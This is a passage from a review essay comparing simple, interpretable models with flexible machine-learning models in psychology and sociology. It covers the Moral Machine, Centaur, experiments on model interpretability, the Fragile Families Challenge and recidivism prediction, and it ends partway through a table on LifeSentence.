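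The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where people decided whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. The study used about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Its starting theory was that people give each kind of character a value, add up the values on each side, and usually save the side with the higher total. A side's total is reduced if its pedestrians are crossing illegally or if the car would have to swerve to save them. This theory, with 22 parameters, predicted 75.6% of held-out choices, and a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8%.

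The theory departed most from the data on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of people sacrificed the humans, so the odd result was almost certainly noise. Revising the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more informative. They occurred in dilemmas where the car could stay in its lane and hit a human crossing illegally, or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. In one dilemma, 30% of people chose to hit the human. The network predicted 27%, but the theory predicted 70% because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the human's greater value. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that people favour humans over animals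 regardless of the circumstances. Another group of errors led them to add a rule that people favour the young over the old.

The researchers revised the theory four times, ending with features for combinations of three conditions, and its accuracy rose to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Anyone can read the weight on each feature, but the final theory has many more parts than the original. It may also still be incomplete, since a lookup table predicted 80.4% of choices. That figure is too high, though, because the researchers tested the table on the data they used to build it.

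The more interesting gains came from three patterns that the researchers found and then tested in preregistered experiments. First, the preference for humans over animals is weaker for criminals. In all 18 comparisons, people saved a criminal over a dog less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or another adult man over a dog. Second, people blame children less for crossing illegally if no adult is with them, which ten of the twelve tests supported. Third, at crossings without a signal, people treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as about half at fault, but treated a man or a large person almost as if they were crossing illegally. All eight tests supported this.

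The network identified dilemmas that people then had to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result about criminals to moral exclusion, meaning that people don't grant criminals the protection they give to other humans. They argue that a wish to punish can't fully explain the result, since the theory already gave criminals a low value and still needed the extra feature. This is plausible, but the experiments tested whether people save criminals less often, not what they think when they decide.

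### One flexible model for many experiments

Most psychologists don't have data on 15 million choices for the behaviour they study. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one flexible model for many kinds of experiment. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments to predict each participant's next choice. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

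Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to correct a simple theory of how people choose between two products that several experts have rated. Another language model had proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert in a tie. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases the best expert's opinion seemed to matter even without a tie, so they replaced the strict order with a weighted mix of the two considerations. The revised rule was still short enough to read and predicted about as well as Centaur. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) extends this method by having a language model write the revisions too.

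Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a model of human cognition, but *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. The paper adds that the same approach would probably work for any data with some statistical regularity, including non-human data. If so, Centaur is extremely unrestrictive, and its success with human choices reveals little about what is distinctive in human thought.

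Centaur reproduces differences between people as well as average behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task in which people can either repeat whatever earned a reward last time or plan ahead using what they know about the task. Some people mostly repeat and others mostly plan, and Centaur's simulated choices show a similar split. But a system trained to imitate people could show this split without planning as they do.

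These objections count against treating Centaur as a theory. They matter much less when researchers use it as a benchmark, because a benchmark only has to predict well. Whether a theory must also predict well is a separate dispute.

### From experiments to social surveys

Sociologists rarely have 179 answers for each combination of features, but they can still compare a simple model with a flexible one. Verhagen (2024), in *Incorporating Machine Learning into Sociological Model-Building*, observes that sociologists often assume straight-line relationships without checking whether the data support them. He proposes giving a flexible machine-learning model the same features as the researcher's own model. The flexible model's accuracy indicates the "fit potential" of those features. If the flexible model is much more accurate than the researcher's, the researcher's equation is probably too simple,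 and the researcher can examine the flexible model to find out what to add. Lundberg, Brand and Jeon (2022), in *Researcher reasoning meets computational capacity*, likewise recommend using algorithms to relax statistical assumptions and direct researchers' attention.

Verhagen's comparison would have shown that the straight line fitted to the mothers' schooling, described earlier, was misleading. The line's completeness was 80%, and a decision tree using the same single feature would have scored 100%.

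A small gap between the errors of simple and complex models is harder to interpret. A machine-learning model may not find all the structure in a survey of a few thousand families, so its error may be well above the lowest achievable. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore treat a completeness score calculated from such a model as an upper limit on true completeness. Complex models have so far predicted life outcomes little better than simple ones. The simple models may be nearly complete for the features used, or both kinds of model may have missed some of the structure.

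Even a reliable estimate of the lowest achievable error applies only to the measured features. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the Zurich students into three groups by how they had valued a few of the lotteries, the lowest achievable error on the other lotteries was about 55, compared with 66 in the original analysis. Adding the groups would have made a nearly complete theory less complete. In the job-training example, the number of vacancies was the same for everyone, so leaving it out would create no gap between a theory's error and the lowest achievable error.

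The comparison can also lead a researcher to make a correct theory worse, because a gap in accuracy doesn't show whether a missing feature was rightly left out. In the earlier example about earnings, adding home ownership to the correct regression raised R² from 0.63 to 0.75 but made every estimated effect wrong. If the noise follows a bell curve, no model with the same three features can do better than 0.75. Measured against that maximum, the correct regression is 84% complete and the wrong one is 100% complete.

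A gap also doesn't show which mechanism is missing. The number of heads so far predicts much of how people continue a made-up series of coin flips, but several mental processes could produce the same lookup table. People might keep a rough count and try to even it out, or they might judge whether the whole sequence looks random. A researcher would need a different experiment to tell these apart, such as one that hides the earlier flips.

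## Do people understand smaller models better?

Rudin and other defenders of small models want people to read the model itself, and they usually assume that having fewer parts makes this easier. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people models and asking them to complete tasks with them. These experiments concern only intrinsic interpretability, so a participant could do well in most of them with a model that is wrong about the world. The results depend heavily on the task. People can more easily work out what a small, visible model will predict, but they aren't reliably better at using it.

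### Guessing apartment prices with a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants used a linear regression to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway. For some participants the model used only two of these features, and for others it used all eight. About half of each group saw the model's coefficients, while the rest saw only which features it used and what it predicted.

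The two-feature model was:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers kept these numbers in the eight-feature model and added small adjustments for the other six features. Both models accounted for 82% of the variance in prices. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Differences in what people did therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from how accurate it was.

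In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced twelve apartments. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models priced them far too high. The researchers invented one of these two, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives it a price of $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if only one person is likely to live there. A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people.

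The table gives the effects in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Task | Comparison | New York prices | Lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing what the model will predict | Two visible coefficients against the other three versions | 0.88 better | 0.98 better |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | 0.06, no clear difference | 0.06, no clear difference |
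| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment | Visible coefficients against hidden ones | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse |

People guessed the model's output much more accurately when it had only two features and they could see its coefficients. If errors followed a bell curve, the average person in this group would have guessed better than about four in five of the others. The improvement required both few features and visible coefficients. People who could see all eight coefficients guessed worst, even worse than people who saw none, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

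People who could predict the simple model well did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price.

People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who could not. The published variances imply a gap between the groups of about $37,000 in the first experiment, or 2% of the model's price, and $6,700 in the second, or 4%. The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. Both groups departed from that price by similar amounts, perhaps because the layout was less strange.

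Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered a second cause. People who couldn't see the coefficients tended to assume the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed it would predict a lower price than it did. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have pulled the estimate down. If so, they corrected the model better partly because they had wrongly expected it to allow for the layout.

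Two further experiments support the idea that visible coefficients distract people. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and seeing its coefficients made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the other, 800 people priced apartments without first guessing the model's output, so no earlier guess could influence them. Visible coefficients again made them worse at correcting mistakes, by about 0.36 standard deviations. This effect largely disappeared among people who saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

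A small model might also be easier to correct because a user can see what it leaves out. A later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* compares this to a model that forecasts how often people go to the cinema. A user who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore the forecast for that person. People with the two-feature apartment model could see six features that it ignored, including the number of bedrooms, but they were not clearly better at correcting its mistakes than people with the eight-feature model.

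The experiments therefore weaken Rudin's example of a judge who notices a wrong entry in a short risk score, since a judge may need a prompt to look at the case before looking at the score. But they also partly support Rudin. The researchers had read the model's coefficients and seen how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price, so they could design apartments that the model would misprice. Seeing the model's workings helped people who studied it at length, even though it hindered members of the public who used the model briefly for a small fee. The experiments don't show how well a judge or a social worker with years of practice would use such a model.

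### Different tests of understanding

Guessing a model's output is close to what Lipton's simulatability test requires. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave a different task to 796 people from a similar online population. Each participant compared ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the model in each pair that would be more accurate in practice. The only real guide was a bar chart for each model showing the features that influenced it most. The researchers trained one model in each pair on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

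The charts showed between one and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. People chose correctly 51% and 54% of the time with charts of the coefficients from two kinds of linear regression, and 55% of the time with charts of random numbers, which the researchers included as a placebo. The experiment varied how many features people saw, not how many the model used, so it doesn't contradict the apartment experiments. But it suggests that being better at guessing a model's output may not help people judge whether the model is good.

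Earlier studies seem to contradict one another, and Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, think this is partly because researchers tested different things under the same name. They separate three meanings of understanding:

- Comprehensibility is how few mistakes a person makes when applying the model to new cases.
- Justifiability is how well the model agrees with what the person already knows.
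- Plausibility is how willing the person is to accept the model as an explanation.

A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days is easy to understand but conflicts with what people know about weather. A rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is also easy to understand and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

Studies mostly find that people understand smaller models better. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) asked people to answer questions using decision tables, trees and lists of rules, and found that people were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) measured how long people took to classify cases and do other tasks with decision trees, and found that larger trees were harder to use.

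Some additions to a model slow readers more than others. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people rules about what an imaginary alien liked to eat in different situations, and asked whether a recommended meal fitted the rules. The alien was imaginary so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants took longer with almost every addition to the rules, but extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. As an example of a new concept, one set of rules defined the alien as "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news, and then used that word in a later line. Participants seemed to prefer a single longer line that spelled out the whole condition.

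A model's layout also affects how well people understand it, and counting the model's features doesn't capture this effect. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) reports that Huysmans and colleagues found people did best with decision tables. But *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment on investment strategies in which people did better with trees than with a table.

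When people judge a model against their own knowledge, they sometimes prefer a larger one. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was more understandable. The students favoured larger models for a dataset about labour, a subject they probably knew something about, and smaller ones for a dataset about prescribing contact lenses, which they probably did not. In a 1993 study, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a model that listed the evidence from every feature for and against a diagnosis. Both studies recorded people's opinions of the models but did not test whether those who preferred the larger models could use them correctly.

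Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short or long rules more plausible. They collected about 1,000 judgements on pairs of rules, one short and one long. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate. For instance, a short rule might identify a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, and a long one by its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The rank correlation between length and preference, which can run from −1 to 1, was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, so people tended to find the longer rules more plausible. It was close to zero for rules about traffic accidents and films.

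Some of this preference came from misunderstanding the word "and". In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated their own experiment with people who had passed a test on the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules about cities vanished, and the one about mushrooms fell to 0.28.

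Participants also paid too little attention to the amount of evidence. One rule about films was right in 52% of 995 cases, and a longer one was right in 53% of 55 cases. When people saw such figures, they favoured rules with the higher percentage, but the number of cases had no detectable effect on their judgements. A long list of familiar causes may therefore persuade readers of a social model even if the data barely support it. This is a reason to distrust people's judgements of plausibility, whether they favour small models or large ones.

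### Complicated algorithms that people can predict

A model can be short and still hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver has to turn left at every chance, except onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. To follow these directions, the driver has to work out which numbers are prime and remember a list of presidents.

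Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, separate computational simplicity from cognitive simplicity. An algorithm is computationally simple if it takes little computation, and cognitively simple if a person can easily grasp what it does. They propose that people can predict an algorithm if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, compact if people can think of it as one idea, and aligned if it applies the idea in the same way as the person predicting it.

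To test this, researchers assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw a feed ranked by their algorithm, but no description of how it worked. They then practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, learning after each choice whether they were right, and finally made more choices without this feedback.

Participants chose correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. Guessing would have given 50%. Participants were correct 80% of the time for the least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions and 62% of the time for the most predictable of the others.

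Computational simplicity was a poor guide to how well people could predict an algorithm's rankings. One algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. A few lines of code can calculate this, yet people predicted the ranking little better than chance. Another algorithm used a large language model to rate how well each post was written. Nobody could follow that calculation, but people predicted the ranking about 80% of the time or better because they already had an idea of good writing.

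Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the algorithms. They made some of them unaligned by adding random noise, which nobody could have predicted perfectly. Others were deliberately strange, such as one that ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their counts of likes and views. The participants also had to discover each rule from examples. Someone who had been told about the commas could have counted them and predicted the ranking almost perfectly. The study shows that when people can see only what an algorithm does, a familiar idea helps them more than a short calculation. This is compatible with the finding that people can predict a small model best when they can see its workings.

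Some people predicted well without understanding the algorithm. Many of those whose feed ranked posts by likes believed that retweets, replies or views mattered too. They still did well because, in the test questions, the posts with more likes also had more retweets, replies and views. Two people whose feed ranked posts by the number of words such as "I" and "me" predicted it almost perfectly by giving lower ranks to posts that were 15 to 17 days old. In this set of posts, age happened to correlate with the use of those words.

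The same thing could happen with a model of school grades. A teacher might predict the model's output well from how poor each family is, even though the model uses the mother's education. The teacher would be right about most children but wrong about a poor child with a highly educated mother. Popowski and colleagues did not test whether people could explain an algorithm's decisions or spot its errors, and they say these tasks may require knowing how it works internally.

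### When economists read a regression with one variable

Even experts can misread a very small model. For *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth asked 257 academic economists questions about a linear regression with a single feature. Some saw a standard table of results, some saw the table with graphs, and some saw only the graphs. The regression's R² was 0.50 in some versions and 0.25 in others.

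The questions were about the range of likely outcomes for one person. Suppose a regression shows that each hour of tutoring raises a pupil's test score by 1 point on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.07. The interval is narrow because the study was large, and it describes the uncertainty about the average effect. Scores still vary among pupils with equal amounts of tutoring, say with a standard deviation of 20 points. A pupil with one hour of tutoring therefore has only about a 50% chance of scoring at least 0.94 points above the average for pupils with none, because one point is tiny compared with the variation among pupils. Someone who looks only at the confidence interval may put that chance at 97.5%. A pupil would need about 33 hours of tutoring to have a 95% chance of scoring above that average.

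Many of the economists underestimated the uncertainty because they ignored the variation that the regression didn't explain. Adding graphs to the table did little to help, but economists who saw only the graphs were substantially more accurate. In *Illusions in Regression Analysis*, a commentary on the survey, Armstrong stresses that even highly competent researchers make such errors.

The usual way of reporting results probably encourages the mistake. In *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), an earlier version of the research, Soyer and Hogarth looked at 441 articles from four leading economics journals. Fewer than 10% of the regression studies reported the size of the leftover variation. More than 40% of those with linear regressions also omitted one of the two figures a reader could have used to calculate it.

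The regression these economists saw already had only one feature, so making it smaller could not have helped them. They did better when they saw less about the coefficient and more of the data. Visible coefficients may have done harm in the apartment experiments for a similar reason, because in both cases a precise number seems to have distracted people from something more important. But neither study measured attention directly.

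### Testing whether readers draw the right causal conclusions

None of these experiments asked participants what would happen if someone changed a cause, although people often read social models to find this out. Kohler and colleagues' review of sociological papers suggests that even trained researchers often get this wrong, but it did not compare smaller models with larger ones.

An experiment could use the earlier invented example about parental income, education and earnings, where the true effects are known. The researchers would randomly assign each reader a regression with education alone, one that adds parental income, or one that adds both parental income and home ownership. Readers would then estimate how much earnings would rise if a programme raised everyone's education by one standard deviation.

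A reader who copied the coefficient on education would be right only with the middle model. The experiment would therefore also need to ask readers whether they can answer the question from the model. A careful reader would notice that the smallest model omits parental income and that the largest wrongly includes home ownership. If small models help people criticise an explanation, readers should notice the missing feature in the smallest model more often than the misplaced one in the largest.

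The researchers could show half the readers a causal diagram to test whether Radford and Joseph's emphasis on theory helps more than a shorter list does. They would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the harm from visible coefficients in the first apartment experiment. Some participants should be sociologists, judges or caseworkers, because Allahyari and Lavesson's students preferred larger models when they knew the subject and smaller ones when they didn't.

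## How much accuracy does a simple social model give up?

For most of the life outcomes researchers have studied, simple models predict almost as well as complex ones when both are tested on the same held-out cases. This is mainly because the complex models predict badly too. There are exceptions, and much of the evidence comes from a single American survey.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Grades were one of six outcomes in the contest described earlier, Salganik and colleagues' Fragile Families Challenge. The other five were the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The contest ran in 2017, after interviewers had collected the age-15 data but before outside researchers could see it. Half of the 4,242 families supplied the training cases. Teams could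 check their predictions against some of the other families on a public leaderboard, and the organisers kept the rest for a final test.

Since 160 teams attempted the same task with methods of their own choosing, the poor results are hard to blame on one researcher or one technique. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that the best held-out R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.03 for job loss and about 0.05 for the remaining three outcomes.

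These scores look even less impressive in grade points, because R² measures squared errors. Suppose that guessing the average grade for every child gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.60 points. A model with an R² of 0.19 then has a typical error of 0.60 × √(1 − 0.19), or 0.54 points. An R² of 0.05 reduces the typical error by only 2.5%.

The organisers' benchmark used four features chosen by an expert on the subject: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, plus an age-nine measure of the outcome or something close to it. This model was only slightly less accurate than the best entries, and it beat many of the others. The comparison slightly overstates the winners' accuracy, because the organisers used the same held-out families to pick the best entry and to score it. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the choice of winner was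 partly luck. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the test families, a different entry came first for grades more than half the time.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, so combining the entries helped little. All the teams also tended to predict poorly for the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades and those who had lost their homes. This suggests that the data limited the teams more than their methods did. But they all learned from the same 2,121 families, so chance patterns in that sample could have skewed every team's predictions in the same way.

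### Nearly five hundred outcomes

Six outcomes might not be representative. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues published results for 484 outcomes from the same survey, covering health, money, schooling and relationships, among other topics. They started with more than 15,000 features from the years up to age nine. For each outcome, they tried up to 340 combinations of scaling method, feature-selection method and model type. They also varied the settings for each model type, which brought the total to as many as 15,160 models per outcome. They chose the best combination on one set of families and scored it on another, so that a chance fit to the first set would not inflate the score.

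Their benchmark was a regression on the single feature that had the strongest linear association with the outcome in the training cases.

The median R² of the winning models was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes they did no better than guessing the average. Their median skill over the one-feature benchmark was 0.01. Low skill is unsurprising where nothing predicts well, so the most predictable tenth of outcomes is a better test. For those outcomes, the median R² was 0.35, but the median skill was still only 0.06. The table shows some of the more predictable outcomes.

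| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² of winning model | R² of one feature | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Carer has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Number of the carer's other biological children at home | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
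| Child has an asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Child's waist measurement | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |

For several of these outcomes, such as household income, a family's past predicts its future well, and one earlier measurement captures most of what can be predicted from the survey.

Height had the largest skill in the table, but that advantage disappeared once the benchmark also included the child's height percentile at age nine. The child's sex alone removes 33% of the squared error, since boys of 15 are taller than girls on average. Adding the percentile removes 43% of the remaining error, bringing the total reduction to 62%. A search through more than 15,000 features found no measurable improvement on these two. For the height that children reported themselves, the winning model did slightly better than the two-feature model, reaching 0.61 rather than 0.58.

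The number of other children at home may be similar. It presumably depends on how many children lived there six years earlier and how old they were, and no single feature records both. Adding one or two well-chosen features might close this gap too, but Cantrell and colleagues tried this only for height.

In 31% of the outcomes, including waist measurement, the benchmark, a one-feature regression, beat the winning model. The procedure could have chosen the benchmark, but it was searching through thousands of models with data on few families. Another model often looked better by chance during selection and then did worse on new cases.

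The search could also miss features that matter only in combination with others, because it allowed at most 50 features in a model and ranked them by how strongly each was associated with the outcome on its own. For example, a feature associated with higher grades for boys and equally lower grades for girls would show no association overall, so the procedure would probably discard it before fitting a model. Still, for the five outcomes that both studies covered, the procedure scored about as well as the winning teams in the Challenge, some of which had spent months on the task.

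### Reoffending and social trends

In an earlier comparison, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model with two features performed nearly the same as COMPAS, the courts' commercial risk score, which uses 137. The two features were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). Dressel and Farid also gave 400 members of the public short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would offend again within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

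However, COMPAS may be a weak representative of complex models. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results for people and for COMPAS. Their logistic regression was right 68% of the time, using only the five facts participants saw about each defendant.

Lin, Jung and colleagues then used records from two other states, which contained ten more features, such as employment and drug use. Adding these to their regression hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, but it improved the ranking of people from low to high risk, as measured by AUC.

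A simple model can match a richer one on accuracy and still be less useful for deciding whom to help. In an invented example, 90 of 1,000 released prisoners will reoffend. A simple model gives everyone a risk of 9%. A richer model correctly gives 200 people a risk of 25% and the other 800 a risk of 5%, so the two groups contain 50 and 40 future offenders. Neither model puts anyone's risk above 50%, so both predict that nobody will reoffend, and both are right about 91% of the people. But a probation service with 200 places on a support programme would reach 50 future offenders by using the richer model. With the simple model, which gives everyone the same risk, it would have to choose at random and would reach only about 18.

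The richer model in this example has an R² of 0.08, which would have looked unimpressive even in the Challenge. Three-quarters of the people it puts in the high-risk group will not reoffend, so its prediction would be a poor reason to keep any one of them in prison. It could still be useful for deciding where to offer help first. In the real data from the state where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that the richer regression ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the state's existing tool. Whether a small loss of accuracy matters therefore depends on the decision, and an agency that looks only at the percentage of correct predictions may not notice the loss.

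Simple models have also held up well in forecasts for whole societies. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative gave teams of researchers 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast some or all of these measures month by month for the following year. In November, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the last six months of the same 12-month period.

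The benchmarks were the average of past values, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those seen before) and a straight-line trend. On average, the researchers' forecasts clearly beat all three benchmarks for only one measure in the first round and five in the second. Teams with simpler statistical models made smaller errors. Teams that considered more outside influences, such as the course of the pandemic, were not clearly more accurate.

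Simpler models had a small advantage, which accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. The teams chose their own methods, so those who preferred simple models may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis did not capture. The forecasts covered the first year of a pandemic, when patterns from the previous three years were an unusually poor guide. Even so, teams that modelled the past figures made more accurate forecasts than the teams, about half of the total, that relied only on theory or intuition.

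### Why extra features add so little

The distinction between irreducible error and learning error, which Lundberg and colleagues used to analyse the Challenge, also helps to explain why skill is so low. Skill can be written as:

skill = [(I_simple − I_complex) − (L_complex − L_simple)] / V

I is a model's irreducible error, L is its learning error, and V is the squared error from guessing the average. The first bracket is the reduction in error from telling more families apart, and the second is the increase in error from having more to learn.

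Adding features can increase learning error enough to cancel the accuracy they add. In ordinary linear regression, if the equation has the right form, learning error is roughly the irreducible error multiplied by the number of coefficients and divided by the number of training cases. Suppose the outcome's variance, V, is 1, the irreducible error is 0.82 with four features and 0.75 with 200, and there are 2,000 families. The small model has five coefficients, counting the constant, so its learning error is about 0.002. The large model's is about 0.075. Both models have an R² of about 0.18, although the extra features contain real information. With 20,000 families, the large model's R² would reach 0.24 while the small model's stayed at 0.18.

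Machine-learning methods reduce this loss by shrinking or dropping coefficients, but they can't remove it. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the survey to 1,000 features and allows only straight-line effects and interactions between pairs of features. The model would still have to estimate 500,500 parameters from data on about 2,000 families.

Many features also repeat one another. A mother's education, her income and the quality of her neighbourhood are different things, but a family that scores high on one usually scores high on the others. Suppose there are k features, each with a correlation of r with the outcome and ρ with every other feature. A linear regression on all of them has, in a very large sample:

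R² = kr² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If each feature has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and 0.8 with every other feature, one feature gives an R² of 0.16, two give 0.18 and ten give just under 0.20. Even a thousand would not raise it above 0.20. If the features were uncorrelated with one another, adding the second would double the R² to 0.32. A survey with 12,942 features may therefore contain far fewer than 12,942 distinct pieces of information about a child's future.

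Noise in the outcome also shrinks any gap between models. Suppose two models could explain 40% and 30% of the variation in children's true school performance. If half of the variation in recorded grades comes from faulty memory and from which term the survey happened to cover, the models would explain only 20% and 15% of the variation in those grades, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 5. Cantrell and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. Scales that combine several survey answers, which should average out some of the noise, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

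Some outcomes vary enormously among people who look alike in the data. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of 0.013 for the best combination of algorithms predicting individual lifespans from basic social and demographic features. Most of the combination's predictions fell between ages 76 and 82, so it could barely distinguish people who died early from those who died late.

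Finally, no model can use a cause that the survey did not record. Several of the families that Lundberg and colleagues interviewed described such causes. One child, Bella, had a happy early childhood and married parents with steady jobs. After she was nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. These events came after the last features in the dataset, so neither the four-feature benchmark nor the most complex entry could use them.

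In other cases the survey asked the right question but recorded too little of the answer. Hennessey, whose grades were far below the prediction, had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother had sometimes thrown her out or called the police. Many children who picked the same option must have had much milder troubles.

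The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The important factors were often specific to one family, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a boy who loved fitness. These accounts are limited because families explain the past knowing how it turned out, and because other children may have lost a parent without their grades suffering. Lundberg and colleagues reduced one source of bias by having someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview.

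The interviews suggest that irreducible error was large, but they can't show how much of the Challenge's total error it made up. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the sample small for so many features, and conclude that the scores don't prove life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They do accept that predictions from the data researchers usually have will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. They also cite a study of people in their forties that predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53.

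### What could change the verdict

The simple models in these comparisons relied on work done before they were fitted. Experts had designed the survey to measure things they thought important, and had already combined many of the raw answers. The survey's scale for material hardship, for example, averages 11 questions about hunger, eviction, unpaid bills and similar problems. A regression on that scale has one feature, but someone had to work out which questions belonged in it. Cantrell and colleagues' one-feature benchmark is also simple to read and use, but finding its feature took a computer search through the whole dataset of a large survey.

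Government registers offer less of this help, because officials record events such as moves, jobs and benefit payments for administrative purposes. Cantrell and colleagues think that flexible models may gain more with registers, because the raw records need more processing and cover far more people. But size alone may not be enough. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) found little further gain beyond about 100,000 people in a Dutch register or 1,000 in a Dutch survey, although the best models did far better than a demographic benchmark.

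Newer kinds of model could also widen the gap. Cantrell and colleagues did not test tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. These models learn in advance from large numbers of artificial datasets, so they can predict outcomes in a new table from the examples it contains, without the usual fitting. They might help most when there are few cases. But *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists limits of 2,000 features for TabPFN-2.5 and 200 for TabPFN-3. These limits are soft, but researchers would probably still have to choose among the families survey's 15,000 features before using either model.

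Language models have already produced a larger gap on a different task. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey as sequences of events, such as finishing school, marrying or retiring, and trained an existing language model further on these texts. The table shows how often three of the models they compared correctly predicted a person's next recorded event.

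| Model | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
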